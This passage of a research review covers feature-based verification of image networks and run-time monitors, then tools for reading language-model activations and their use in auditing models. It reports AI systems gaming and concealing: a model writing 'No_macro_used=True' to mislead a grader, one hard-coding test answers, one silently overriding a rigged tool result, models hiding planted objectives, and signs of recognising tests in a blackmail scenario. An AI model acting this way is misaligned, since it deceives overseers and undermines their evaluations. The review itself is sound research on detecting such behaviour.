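Formica, Gregis and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks*, replicated the method on new networks and compared their results with the original ones. *Precision* is the share of inputs in the box that have the feature, and *recall* is the share of inputs with the feature that fall in the box. These are averages on test images, with one rule for each feature:

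| Network | Task | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet (original) | Track a runway's centre line | 76.7% | 61.9% |
| YOLOv4-Tiny (original) | Detect objects in traffic | 74.3% | 32.1% |
| MNIST network (replication) | Recognise handwritten digits | 99.6% | 60.3% |
| Lymphoma network (replication) | Tell three cancers apart | 99.4% | 46.1% |

Some of the original rules failed badly on new images. A TaxiNet rule for "no skid marks" was always right on the images used to fit it, but its precision and recall on test images were both 0%. The replication's high precision offers limited reassurance, because its features were the classes themselves or groups of them, such as "a 2 or a 7", which the networks had already been trained to separate. For lymphoma, Formica and colleagues also kept only image patches that the published network had classified with a score above 95%, so a network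 of the same design supplied the labels.

Recall determines how much of a safety requirement a proof covers. Suppose a verifier proved that YOLOv4-Tiny responds correctly everywhere in its box for "pedestrian present". The recall of that rule is 35%, so the proof would not apply to 65% of the test images with pedestrians. More boxes could cover more of these images, but each box would need its own proof.

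### Regions in the latent space of an image generator

A generative model produces images from latent vectors, so an analyst can look at what a region contains. Bharadhwaj and colleagues use one in their framework AuditAI:

1. Train a generative model and an encoder that turns images into its latent vectors.
2. Find the coordinates that change one property of the image, such as the clouds.
3. Train a classifier that reads the same latent vectors.
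4. For each test image, let those coordinates vary by up to ε and compute bounds on the class scores, using a refined form of interval bound propagation.
5. Report the *verified error*, the share of images for which the bounds do not guarantee the correct class throughout.

They applied this to photographs of towers, where the classifier had to recognise vegetation, to faces, where it had to recognise glasses, and to chest X-rays. The verified errors were:

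| Classifier and variation | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1.0 | ε = 1.5 | ε = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetation, clouds vary | 2% | 14% | 32% | 44% |
| Vegetation, brightness varies | 1% | 18% | 35% | 49% |
| Glasses, head pose varies | 1% | 20% | 37% | 48% |
| Pneumonia, variation within the class | 2% | 12% | 24% | 43% |

The result in the first row is close to a proof that the output does not depend on the weather. At ε = 0.5, the guarantee holds for 98% of test images, but it covers only clouds the generator can produce within that distance. Because ε measures distance in latent space, not an amount of cloud, a person has to look at the generated images to judge how much the weather varies within that distance.

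Larger ranges can include unrealistic images. Bharadhwaj and colleagues showed online workers pairs of real and generated chest X-rays and asked which was real. The workers were right about half the time for ε up to 1.0, as expected from guessing, and more than 70% of the time for ε of 4.0 or more. The researchers therefore advise against reporting verified results for such large ranges. The workers could not judge whether an X-ray still showed pneumonia. An existing pneumonia classifier gave the intended label to 85% of the generated X-rays at ε = 0.5 and 75% at ε = 2.0, so some of them may have shown the wrong condition.

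The team also changed the brightness of tower photographs directly in the pixels. Of 1,000 images certified at ε = 0.5, they counted 96 as vulnerable to attack in pixel space. This count may be too high because it relies on bounds, but a certificate for brightness as the generator represents it does not guarantee the same result for every real change in brightness.

AuditAI trains the classifier to make the proofs easier, so it is not purely post-hoc. *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications* (Hanspal and Lomuscio, 2023) stays closer to the network under review. It splits the network into an encoder and a readout, and attaches an invertible layer to the encoder that leads to a new latent space. The verifier then passes a region through only the inverse of that layer and the readout, whereas earlier methods passed it through a whole image generator and then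 the whole network. The new latent space may still require retraining the network.

Many of their proofs concern a line between two images of the same thing, such as a face turned left and right. If the images have latent vectors a and b, the line consists of

z(t) = a + t(b − a), with t between 0 and 1.

In the toy case, the points (0, t) form the line from an untagged to a tagged healthy knee. Readout B's score is −1 everywhere on this line, while readout A's is 3t − 1.5, which is positive when t exceeds 0.5.

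For a network that classifies faces by gender, Hanspal and Lomuscio proved that the answer stayed the same along 99 of 100 such lines, taking 0.4 seconds per proof on average. The older approach proved this for 61 lines with a small image generator and none with a large one. For a ResNet18 that recognises traffic signs, they proved it for 94 or 96 of 100 lines, depending on the size of the latent space.

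But a line is a tiny part of a latent space. When every coordinate could vary at once, robustness was provable for fewer than 10% of the images tested, even with ε as small as 0.01. The high success rates therefore apply to a few chosen variations and don't guarantee robustness when several properties change together in other ways.

Latent counterexamples also need checking. When Hanspal and Lomuscio converted theirs back into images, only 34% of the face images and 85% of the traffic sign images still fooled the full network. A short search nearby raised these figures to 100% and 92%.

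Work from 2025 extends both approaches. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a verifier that handles generators with smooth activation functions, whereas earlier work assumed functions made of straight pieces. It recommends examining each counterexample to see whether the checked network or the generator failed. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) groups the latent vectors of driving images by the control action they require. It then verifies two driving controllers over these groups against requirements written in temporal logic, which can express what must always or eventually happen.

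### Requirements written in words

The vision-language model CLIP can also supply features for a proof, without labelled images. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) uses it to state requirements such as "if the network predicts 'truck', wheels are more strongly present than ears".

They tested a ResNet18 that sorts photographs into ten classes with 96.7% accuracy. First, they fitted a map from its 512-number latent vector z to CLIP's space, z' = Mz + d. If p and q are CLIP's vectors for "wheels" and "ears", scaled to length 1, then wheels count as more strongly present when

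z' · (p − q) > 0.

The length of z' does not matter, since it affects both sides of the comparison equally. The network's readout is one weighted sum per class, so the requirement reduces to linear inequalities, which a solver can check in seconds.

Mangal and colleagues drew up 522 comparisons from the dataset's labels and tried to verify those that held for at least 95% of training images. The regions were the smallest box around all images that the network assigned to a class, the smallest box around the correctly classified ones, and smaller boxes around groups of images that activate similar neurons. For trucks, "rectangular" over "patterned" came closest to holding in the largest box, while the solver found large violations of "wheels" over "coloured eyes". The smaller boxes had fewer violations, but the three in which every comparison held each contained only one input. They conclude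 that the properties hold only in small regions.

They describe a satisfied requirement as a sign that the network predicts "truck" for the right reasons, but this confuses what the network encodes with what its output relies on. In the toy box where z1 is at least 0.8 and z2 is at most 0.5, joint narrowing is stronger than the tag everywhere, so "if the readout predicts arthritis, narrowing is stronger than the tag" holds for any readout, including A. The requirement would have to compare outputs with and without wheels to prove that the output depends on them.

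*Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (2025) builds on this work but measures how often such comparisons hold instead of proving them. It uses the comparisons to locate faults and monitor the network at runtime.

### Proofs shortened by an explanation

Understanding how a network works can also make a proof about it shorter. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves lower bounds on the accuracy of 151 small transformers. Each had one layer and had learned to return the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are only about 16.8 million possible inputs, so the researchers could also test every input and compare the bounds with the true accuracy.

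They found that the networks give each number an attention weight that rises about 3.4-fold when the number increases by 1, and then copy the number with the most weight. This structure allows a shortcut. Take the input 7, 20, 12, 3. If the network is right on every sequence that keeps the maximum (20) and the last number (3) and uses only one of the other two, such as 7, 20, 7, 3 or 12, 20, 12, 3, then it must also be right on the original. The proof can therefore skip most inputs:

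| Proof | Computer operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2^47 | 99.9% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Also use the explanation to simplify the attention and copying steps | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| The same, without one refinement of the bounds | 2^21 | 34.9% |

The true accuracy is the same in every row. The shorter proofs give lower figures because they assume the worst possible value for anything the explanation leaves out. An incomplete explanation therefore lowers the proved accuracy instead of giving false confidence, which is a strict way to handle the coverage premise. At a fixed proof length, explanations that matched the network more closely tended to give better bounds.

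Assuming the worst case for every error gives loose bounds when the errors multiply. If each of three factors could be 10% too high, their product could be 33% too high, and with twelve factors it could be more than three times the true value. Gross and colleagues had this problem within a single layer. When they simplified several matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual one, and the proof no longer guaranteed anything useful. Large networks have many more places where such errors can build up. Finding the largest of four numbers was also an unusually easy task to specify, because it has an exact mathematical definition, which detecting arthritis in an X-ray does not.

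### Inputs outside the verified region

A proof for one region gives no guarantee outside it. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023) points out that most verification covers small regions around known inputs, although a network in use will very probably receive inputs that are not close to any of them. Relying on the proof in deployment therefore requires a *run-time monitor*, which checks each new input and rejects it or refers it to a person if it falls outside the region.

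AuditAI's monitor checks whether the relevant latent coordinate lies in an approved range. The range runs from the average lower limit of the verified regions minus one standard deviation to their average upper limit plus one standard deviation. The monitor can therefore approve inputs that no proof covers. Suppose the analyst has verified regions around two images, one with a coordinate of 0 and the other with a coordinate of 4, using ε = 0.5. The regions run from −0.5 to 0.5 and from 3.5 to 4.5, but the approved range runs from −0.5 to 4.5. It includes an image at 2, which lies in neither region. The monitor also ignores the other coordinates, so an image can pass even if it differs from every verified image in those coordinates.

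Bharadhwaj and colleagues trained a network on chest X-rays from CheXpert and tested it on 5,000 from another collection. Its accuracy was 84% for pneumonia and 86% for edema (fluid in the lungs), compared with 80% and 81% for a network trained to resist pixel changes. These figures cover all 5,000 images, so we cannot tell from them whether the range check would have caught the errors.

Box rules can also serve as monitors, and the original TaxiNet results indicate their error rates. A network that tracks a runway's centre line should not operate when the line is missing. The rule for "line absent" was always right when it applied, but it applied to only 12% of the test images without a line, so a monitor that rejected only those images would let the rest through. Accepting only images that satisfy the rule for "line present" would be safer. This rule accepted every test image with a line,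 but 7% of the images it accepted had none.

In the developers' test on 2,000 runway images, 1,822 satisfied the "present" rule and 79 satisfied the "absent" rule, so at least 99 satisfied neither. A strict monitor would reject these, and the system would need a safe way to continue without the network.

A monitor has to run on every input, so its speed also matters. *Prophecy* (2025), which describes a tool for learning rules from neuron activations, found that using the learned classifier directly instead of checking extracted rules cut inference time by about 70% on average for image models.

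A monitor can also estimate how unusual an input is without using a fixed region. In *Quantifying the Importance of Latent Features in Neural Networks*, Alshareef, Berthier and colleagues divided the values of a few latent features into intervals and fitted a Bayesian network, a set of probability tables that link the features in successive layers, to assign each input a probability. To test how the probabilities respond to changes in the data, they moved one feature at a time to a neighbouring interval. In one experiment with six features, the effect on the most sensitive feature was about three times that on the least sensitive, by one of their measures. A monitor based on these probabilities would therefore detect some changes more easily than others.

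Monitors can also read a model's inputs or outputs instead of its latent representations. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) compares monitors that use a robot model's camera images, internal activations or predicted actions on six tasks. Such comparisons are useful because a monitor that reads the same representation as the readout may fail on the same inputs. If the encoder maps an unfamiliar object to the same vector as a familiar one, no check on that vector can distinguish them.

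### Safety arguments for vehicles

Before a company can sell an automated car, it has to show that the risk of harm is low enough. It does this with a *safety argument*, which divides a main claim, such as "the car detects pedestrians reliably enough", into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. Schwalbe's doctoral thesis, *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance* (2022), proposes a template for safety arguments about camera systems that use neural networks, organised around three types of error: poor generalisation, lack of robustness and faulty internal logic. Evidence from latent representations is most useful for the third.

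One example in the thesis is the rule "eyes usually belong to an obstacle". An object detector has no output for eyes, so Schwalbe trains a probe to find them in an inner layer. Schwalbe then uses *fuzzy logic*, in which statements can be partly true, to measure how well the detector follows the rule. Suppose the probe gives "eye" a value of 0.9 but the detector gives "pedestrian" only 0.2 at the same place. Under one common definition, the rule's truth value is 1 − 0.9 + 0.2 = 0.3, which is low enough to raise an alarm. According to the thesis, this kind of monitoring uncovered a substantial share of errors.

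A safety argument can also use evidence that falls short of proof. Schwalbe (2021), in *Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings*, tested whether three image networks represent body parts in the same way for near and distant people. A network that recognised arms and legs only at close range could miss a distant pedestrian. Probes for five body parts worked about equally well at the sizes tested, after Schwalbe accounted for the score's penalty on small objects. But the annotations allowed a size estimate for only about 46% of the people. Very small figures and crowds generally lacked the necessary markings, so the evidence does not cover some of the pedestrians who are hardest to detect.

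A proof over a latent region would support one small claim in such an argument, for example that the detector's answer stays "pedestrian" throughout the region. Even a proof with no gaps would be of little use unless the company also had good evidence that the region contains the pedestrians the car will meet, that the monitor notices when an input lies outside it, and that the car can then slow down or stop safely.

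### What ties a region to a named feature

Except for the proofs about the largest of four numbers, these proofs all concern a region of vectors or the images that a generator makes from it. Whether the region corresponds to clouds, pedestrians or joint narrowing depends on a mapping that researchers have tested only on examples. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that their verification is sound only relative to the meaning of each word in CLIP. Their map from ResNet18 to CLIP accounted for 79% of the variance on test images. In one case, CLIP correctly classified a photograph as an aeroplane but classified the vector mapped from ResNet18 as a ship.

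Hanspal and Lomuscio likewise warn that a latent region may include unintended images and leave out intended ones. They measure how closely the region matches the intended variations, but do not prove that it matches. *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space* (2025) aims to guarantee the mapping as well, for systems that change over time. Its requirements concern regions of a state space that the analyst can define mathematically, whereas nobody has such a definition for "cloudy" or "narrowed joint" in an image.

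A wrong mapping can make a verifier pass a faulty readout and reject a sound one, even if its calculations are correct. Suppose that every narrowed joint in the radiologist's examples has a tag and no normal joint does. The decision tree could then split on z2 instead of z1 and produce the rule "the joint has narrowed if z2 is above 0.5", which fits every example but mislabels healthy joints that have a tag. In the box defined by this rule, A's score is always above 0, so the verifier proves that A diagnoses arthritis "whenever the joint has narrowed". It rejects B and returns (0, 1) as a counterexample, although B is right about this tagged healthy knee.

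Testing the rule on examples in which the tag and the joint vary separately would expose this error, but a test still only gives statistical evidence. If a rule made no mistakes on 300 independent images, its true error rate could still be as high as 1% at the 95% confidence level, and no proof about the box can reduce that uncertainty.

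## Reading the activations of large language models

A pneumonia classifier has one task, so clinicians can list the signs it should use and the hospital tags it should ignore. Nobody can write such a list for a general-purpose language model, because people use it to debug code, plan meals and ask about symptoms. A user's nationality should affect an answer about visas, but not the mark the model gives an essay. Each kind of request needs its own list, and developers do not know them all in advance.

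An audit of a language model therefore usually starts from the output and asks what drives a given behaviour. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. When Gemma-3-27B explained a 50-line script, it usually wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, but the correct range is 2 to 11. The function's parameters were named "max" and "min". Renaming them "a" and "b" reduced the error from 26 of 30 responses to 1. Hardly anyone would have thought to list the parameter names as a spurious feature.

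Researchers usually call a language model's latent representations *activations*. Each layer produces one activation vector per token, so a conversation of 1,000 tokens yields 1,000 vectors at a single layer, each with thousands of coordinates. A probe tests these vectors for one feature the analyst has named, and a sparse autoencoder splits them into directions that someone still has to label. Two newer tools use a second language model to describe an activation in sentences.

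### Activation oracles

An *activation oracle* is a language model that accepts activations as part of its input and answers questions about them. *LatentQA* had already trained a model to answer open-ended questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, used more varied training data and tested the result on tasks unlike the training. To question an oracle about a conversation, an analyst:

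1. runs the conversation through the model under review, called the *target*, and stores activations from a middle layer;
2. writes a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?", with one placeholder token for each stored activation;
3. adds each activation to the oracle's own vector at the matching placeholder, just after the oracle's second layer;
4. reads the oracle's answer.

If h is the oracle's vector at a placeholder and v is the stored activation, step 3 computes

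h' = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖.

The added term has the same length as h, so activations from different layers are added at the same strength. For example, if h = (3, 4) and v = (0, 2), then h has length 5 and h' = (3, 4) + 5 × (0, 1) = (3, 9).

The oracle starts as a copy of the target and learns from about a million examples. Some are questions about hidden instructions the researchers had given the target, and others are yes-or-no questions about a text. In the largest group, the oracle has to predict up to 20 tokens that came before or after the stored activations. Examples in this group need no labels, so any text can supply them.

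Karvonen and colleagues tested oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. In one task, the model hints at a secret word such as "moon" but never writes it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, and the best earlier tool that reads a model's internals named it 4% of the time. When the secret was an encoded instruction in the prompt, the oracle was right 59% of the time and the best earlier tool 52%. But on one of the three secret-keeping tasks, a simple prompting trick worked better than the oracle.

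An oracle is in effect a very large nonlinear probe, so it can reach a correct answer through computation that the target did not perform. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes one form of this problem, *text inversion*, in which the oracle reconstructs the text around an activation and answers from that text. If a customer wrote "this is the third time I've called", an oracle could recover those words and infer that the customer was angry, even if the target had not represented anger.

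To rule this out, Karvonen, Chua and their co-workers fine-tuned models on invented biographies of 100 people. They gave each model only a person's name and asked the oracle for facts such as the person's favourite food. These facts were not in the text, so the oracle could not answer by recovering it. Accuracy was about 14% for the openly available models, up from 5% without oracle training, and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. The oracles therefore read information that was not in the text. But the openly available models answered correctly more than 80% of the time when the researchers asked them directly, so the oracles missed most of what the models could recall. The models may not have learned the facts robustly, since they were close to guessing on yes-or-no versions of the questions.

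Oracles also answer when they have little evidence, because they are not trained to express uncertainty. The researchers list frequent wrong guesses among the main limitations.

### Natural language autoencoders

An oracle's answer may be influenced by the question. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a method that uses no questions. One language model, the *verbalizer*, describes an activation in words, and a second, the *reconstructor*, tries to rebuild the activation from those words alone. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains that researchers cannot check a description directly, because nobody knows what an activation really encodes, but they can measure how well the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from it.

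Training has two stages:

1. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and summarises what a model would need to consider in order to predict the next word. The verbalizer learns to produce this summary from the target's activation at the end of the snippet, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary.
2. The verbalizer writes descriptions of many new activations, and the reconstructor turns each description into a vector ĥ. Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions for which the error ‖h − ĥ‖² is small. At the same time, the reconstructor learns to reduce the same error.

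The standard score is the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the mean activation. Always returning the mean gives 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. The first stage typically reaches 0.3 to 0.4, and the second stage 0.6 to 0.8. Even at 0.8, a fifth of the variance is missing from the words, and as with a sparse autoencoder, the missing part may include a feature with a large effect on the output.

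The second stage does not require descriptions to be readable or true. The two models could develop a private code, for instance by encoding information in the order of sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such a code by shuffling, paraphrasing and translating the descriptions. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

False statements in the descriptions are a bigger problem. For the autoencoder trained on Claude Opus 4.6, *How robust are natural language autoencoders* quotes an accuracy of 64% for claims about the theme of a text, 28% for claims about people and other named entities, and 24% for claims about details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text did not mention.

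Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that true claims were more likely to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens, so they give more weight to repeated themes than to single details. Deleting a true claim also harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy for checking individual claims. Both results concern claims about the input text, which an analyst can read anyway. They may not carry over to claims about things that are not in the text, which are the claims an analyst needs the tool for.

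*How robust are natural language autoencoders* also tests whether a good reconstruction implies true descriptions. It trained autoencoders on the small model Qwen2.5-7B, in one case with deliberately false summaries in the first stage. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the claims in the finished descriptions:

| Summaries in the first stage | Variance explained | Claims judged true |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 7.6% |
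| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.7% |

With ordinary summaries, the share of true claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning. In another run, every first-stage summary ended with a call to destroy Carthage, which reinforcement learning removed within 100 steps. Reinforcement learning therefore removes text that does not help the reconstruction, but it can keep false claims that help with it.

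One likely explanation is that even the false descriptions almost always quoted the last token correctly. An autoencoder trained only on the part of each summary about the last token still reached 0.67. False words can also be informative if they vary consistently with the input. In the toy case, a verbalizer that wrote "cat" for a tagged knee and "dog" for an untagged one would allow a perfect reconstruction of z2, but a reader would learn nothing about tags from its words.

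The experiment used a small model and little training data. The Opus 4.6 autoencoder's descriptions contain far more true claims, although it explains less variance (0.61). This suggests that variance explained is a poor guide to whether the descriptions are true.

### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic investigated the model's behaviour using activation oracles and sparse autoencoder features, among other tools, according to its *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and safety tests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how natural language autoencoders contributed to the same audit and how the results were checked by other means.

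Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one transcript, the descriptions mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". Across five transcripts, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language of the coming answer and rarely mentioned other foreign languages.

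The researchers suspected faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. They later found such examples in the training data, which is good evidence because it does not depend on the autoencoder. Retraining the model without those examples would test more directly whether they caused the behaviour.

In another case, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had computed 491 before it called the tool. The team compared this with an *attribution graph*, which estimates how much sparse autoencoder features contribute to a particular output. Features for "ends with 91" were already active while the model read the problem, and according to the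 graph, this early result influenced the answer more than the tool's output did.

The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model reported its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the model registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. The attribution graph supports their account of the arithmetic but does not test this conclusion.

### Signs that a model recognises a test

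The audit also looked for *unverbalized evaluation awareness*, where a model represents a conversation as a test without writing this down. Test results can mislead if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. In one scenario, the model learns that the engineer who plans to replace it is having an affair, and the testers watch for blackmail. In one transcript of this scenario, Opus 4.6 did not attempt blackmail and its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but a description of one activation read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

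Nobody can look up whether such a description is right. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore changed conditions that should make a conversation look more or less like a test, and checked whether their measure changed accordingly. They described the activations at 50 random tokens of each response and flagged the transcript if any description referred to a test:

- They flagged 4% of transcripts from internal use of Anthropic's coding tool, but more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 test sets. In seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it was in a test.
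- Adding a vector associated with being tested raised the share of flagged transcripts, and subtracting it lowered the share.
- Rewriting prompts to look more realistic lowered the share or left it unchanged in all 11 test sets tried, although several of the differences were within the noise.

Flagging a transcript if even one of its 50 descriptions mentions a test magnifies small error rates. If each description had a 0.1% chance of wrongly mentioning a test, about 5% of ordinary transcripts would be flagged. The researchers call the rule arbitrary and recommend the measure only for comparing conditions. The measure can also miss cases. In the blackmail scenario, the model openly wrote about being tested in more transcripts than the measure flagged.

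The measure changed as it should in all three comparisons, which is good evidence that it tracks something about tests in the representation. Testing whether the model would have behaved differently without that information requires an intervention.

### Editing a description to change an activation

The reconstructor makes one kind of intervention easy. An analyst edits the description, converts both versions into vectors, and adds the difference between them to the original activation:

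h' = h + α‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖, where Δ = ĥ_edited − ĥ_original.

Here α sets the strength of the change. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on Opus 4.6 with a prompt in which the user asked for an odd number, but which also stated that even numbers earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description of a single token made odd answers much more common, and a random vector had a smaller effect. The edited descriptions still mentioned even numbers, so the edit cannot have worked just by promoting the word "odd".

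This is better evidence of dependence than a description alone, but the model's preference for even numbers changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce the setup through Anthropic's public interface. In a similar experiment with a rhyme, steering from "rabbit" towards "mouse" worked only about half the time. Replacing the activation outright had no effect on Opus 4.6, although it worked on Haiku 3.5 at a layer that earlier research had linked to planning rhymes.

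### Later system cards

Anthropic continued to use such tools for later models. During its audit, Claude Mythos Preview was instructed not to use macros in a script, but it used one anyway and added a line that set "No_macro_used=True". According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the autoencoder's output described this line as a way to mislead a grader, a purpose that never appeared in the model's own text. The model's system card has separate sections on unverbalized awareness of tests and of graders.

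Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 followed in June 2026. As Karvonen and colleagues (2026) note, it applies interpretability tools to questions with no known answer, and most of the examples come with warnings about how far to trust the tools. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 includes an analysis of model internals in its section on the reliability of the alignment assessment.

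### Searching for a planted objective

The case studies do not show how often these tools point to a real cause, or whether an auditor would do as well without them. Researchers measure both by planting flaws in models, as they do with image classifiers.

Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit errors in *reward models*, the programs that score a model's answers during training. Its training texts described 52 invented biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. The model learned to act on 47 of them and to conceal that it was doing so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three identified it. With only four teams, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 19% to 99%. Success also depended heavily on access to the training data,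 so the result is weak evidence of what the teams could have learned from activations alone.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later gave the task to an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. With a natural language autoencoder, the agent could identify the objective without access to the training data, but sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. In a typical success, the agent noticed chocolate in an unlikely recipe, then found a description of this as a known bias of reward models.

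Several choices helped the autoencoder. Its verbalizer and reconstructor started as copies of the model under audit, so their weights already held some knowledge of the invented biases. An auditor of a real model could also start from copies of it. The choice of layer helped too. An autoencoder trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from activations, because they thought the earlier rules had undervalued it.

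### AuditBench

Because one model with one objective is a narrow test, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 copies of the language model Llama-3.3-70B, four for each of 14 behaviours. The behaviours included flattery, opposition to AI regulation and a subtle preference for Russia's interests. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers also trained all the models not to confess, using a stronger method for half of them.

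An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of a run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
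| Forcing the first words of an answer, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three, without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best prompting tools worked only when a helper model generated many varied prompts. On its own, the agent did not use the text-continuation tool at all in two-thirds of the runs where it was available.

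Five tools read or changed activations: activation oracles, sparse autoencoders, the *logit lens* (which converts a middle layer's activation directly into word predictions) and two kinds of steering vector. Their average effect, compared with chat alone, depended on how the target had been trained:

| How the target learned the behaviour | Training against confession | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
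| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Weaker | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

Activation-based tools helped a lot in some cases. For one model that opposed AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. But it succeeded in 15 with each of two prompting tools. Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and no activation-based tool helped reveal this. When a helper made the model write user messages, the invented users often said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs.

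The agent can also fail to use good evidence from a tool. Some models cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder found a feature for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles. Honesty steering often made models admit to faults they did not have, so the agent pursued false leads.

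Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect stronger agents to need less help with their tools. The benchmark does not give a false-alarm rate, because every model in it has a planted behaviour and the agent always makes ten guesses.

### Explaining behaviour that nobody planted

In August 2026, Karvonen and colleagues tested activation-reading tools on behaviour that had arisen by itself. Their method, CHIVE, uses counterfactual prompt edits, meaning changes to a prompt that show what the model would have done otherwise:

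1. Run the target on thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, and collect 30 responses to each.
2. Have an investigator model pick out an unexpected behaviour and write a yes-or-no question that defines it.
3. Have the investigator edit the prompt in 10 to 15 different ways, with 30 new responses each time, while another model counts how often the behaviour occurs.
4. Have a judge score how well these experiments support the investigator's explanation.

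Small details in the prompt often changed the output. One target turned a light comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". With "I love being accepted" instead, the story stayed a comedy. Another target invented a file name because its instructions allowed "NO other text", so it could not point out that the file was missing.

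The researchers turned the experiments into claims of the form "this edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points". True claims came from edits that had changed the rate by at least 50 points, and false ones from edits that had changed it by at most 15. The false claims were also plausible, because the investigator had thought them worth testing.

Claude Opus 4.8 then read each transcript and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs it could also call an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder up to five times. On 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B, none of the three tools improved on reading the transcript alone. The change in AUC was between −0.012 and +0.004 at every setting tried, and every 95% confidence interval included zero. The tools gave no improvement on Qwen3-8B either, or when GPT-5.5 or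 Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions.

Opus 4.8 took the tools into account. They sometimes helped, for example by revealing an association that the target had memorised, and sometimes misled Opus, and the gains and losses cancelled out. The outputs usually described both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. In a separate analysis of the natural language autoencoder, a judge found an explicit statement that the feature caused the behaviour for only 0.6% of the claims where the edit changed the behaviour.

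The same edits were more useful as training data. After training on thousands of results, Qwen3-8B and a much larger Qwen model predicted how new edits would affect their own behaviour about as well as Opus 4.8 did from the transcript. But when the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and a Llama model on data about each other, each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other model itself did. The researchers found no sign that access to its own internal state helped a model make these predictions.

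### Why planted behaviour is easier to find

Part of the disagreement probably comes from how researchers plant behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence from Minder and colleagues that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of the representation. If "moon" is active in a conversation that never mentions the moon, an auditor has an obvious lead. Karvonen and colleagues point out that naturally occurring behaviour rarely gives such a lead, because its cause is usually in the prompt. For the faulty script explanation, a description that mentioned "max", "min" and a range of numbers would tell an auditor nothing beyond what is in the transcript.

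The other part is that a model may encode information that its output does not rely on. Readouts A and B share an encoder, so even a perfect verbalizer would give the same description of a tagged healthy knee for both, although only A relies on the tag. In a language model, an analyst can read a later layer, where more of the computation has taken place, but a list of that layer's contents still does not show which item led to another.

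Karvonen and colleagues leave open whether activations lack this information or current tools fail to extract it. If activations lack it, an auditor would need tools that also examine the model's weights. If the information is present but current tools miss it, training them on the results of prompt edits might help.

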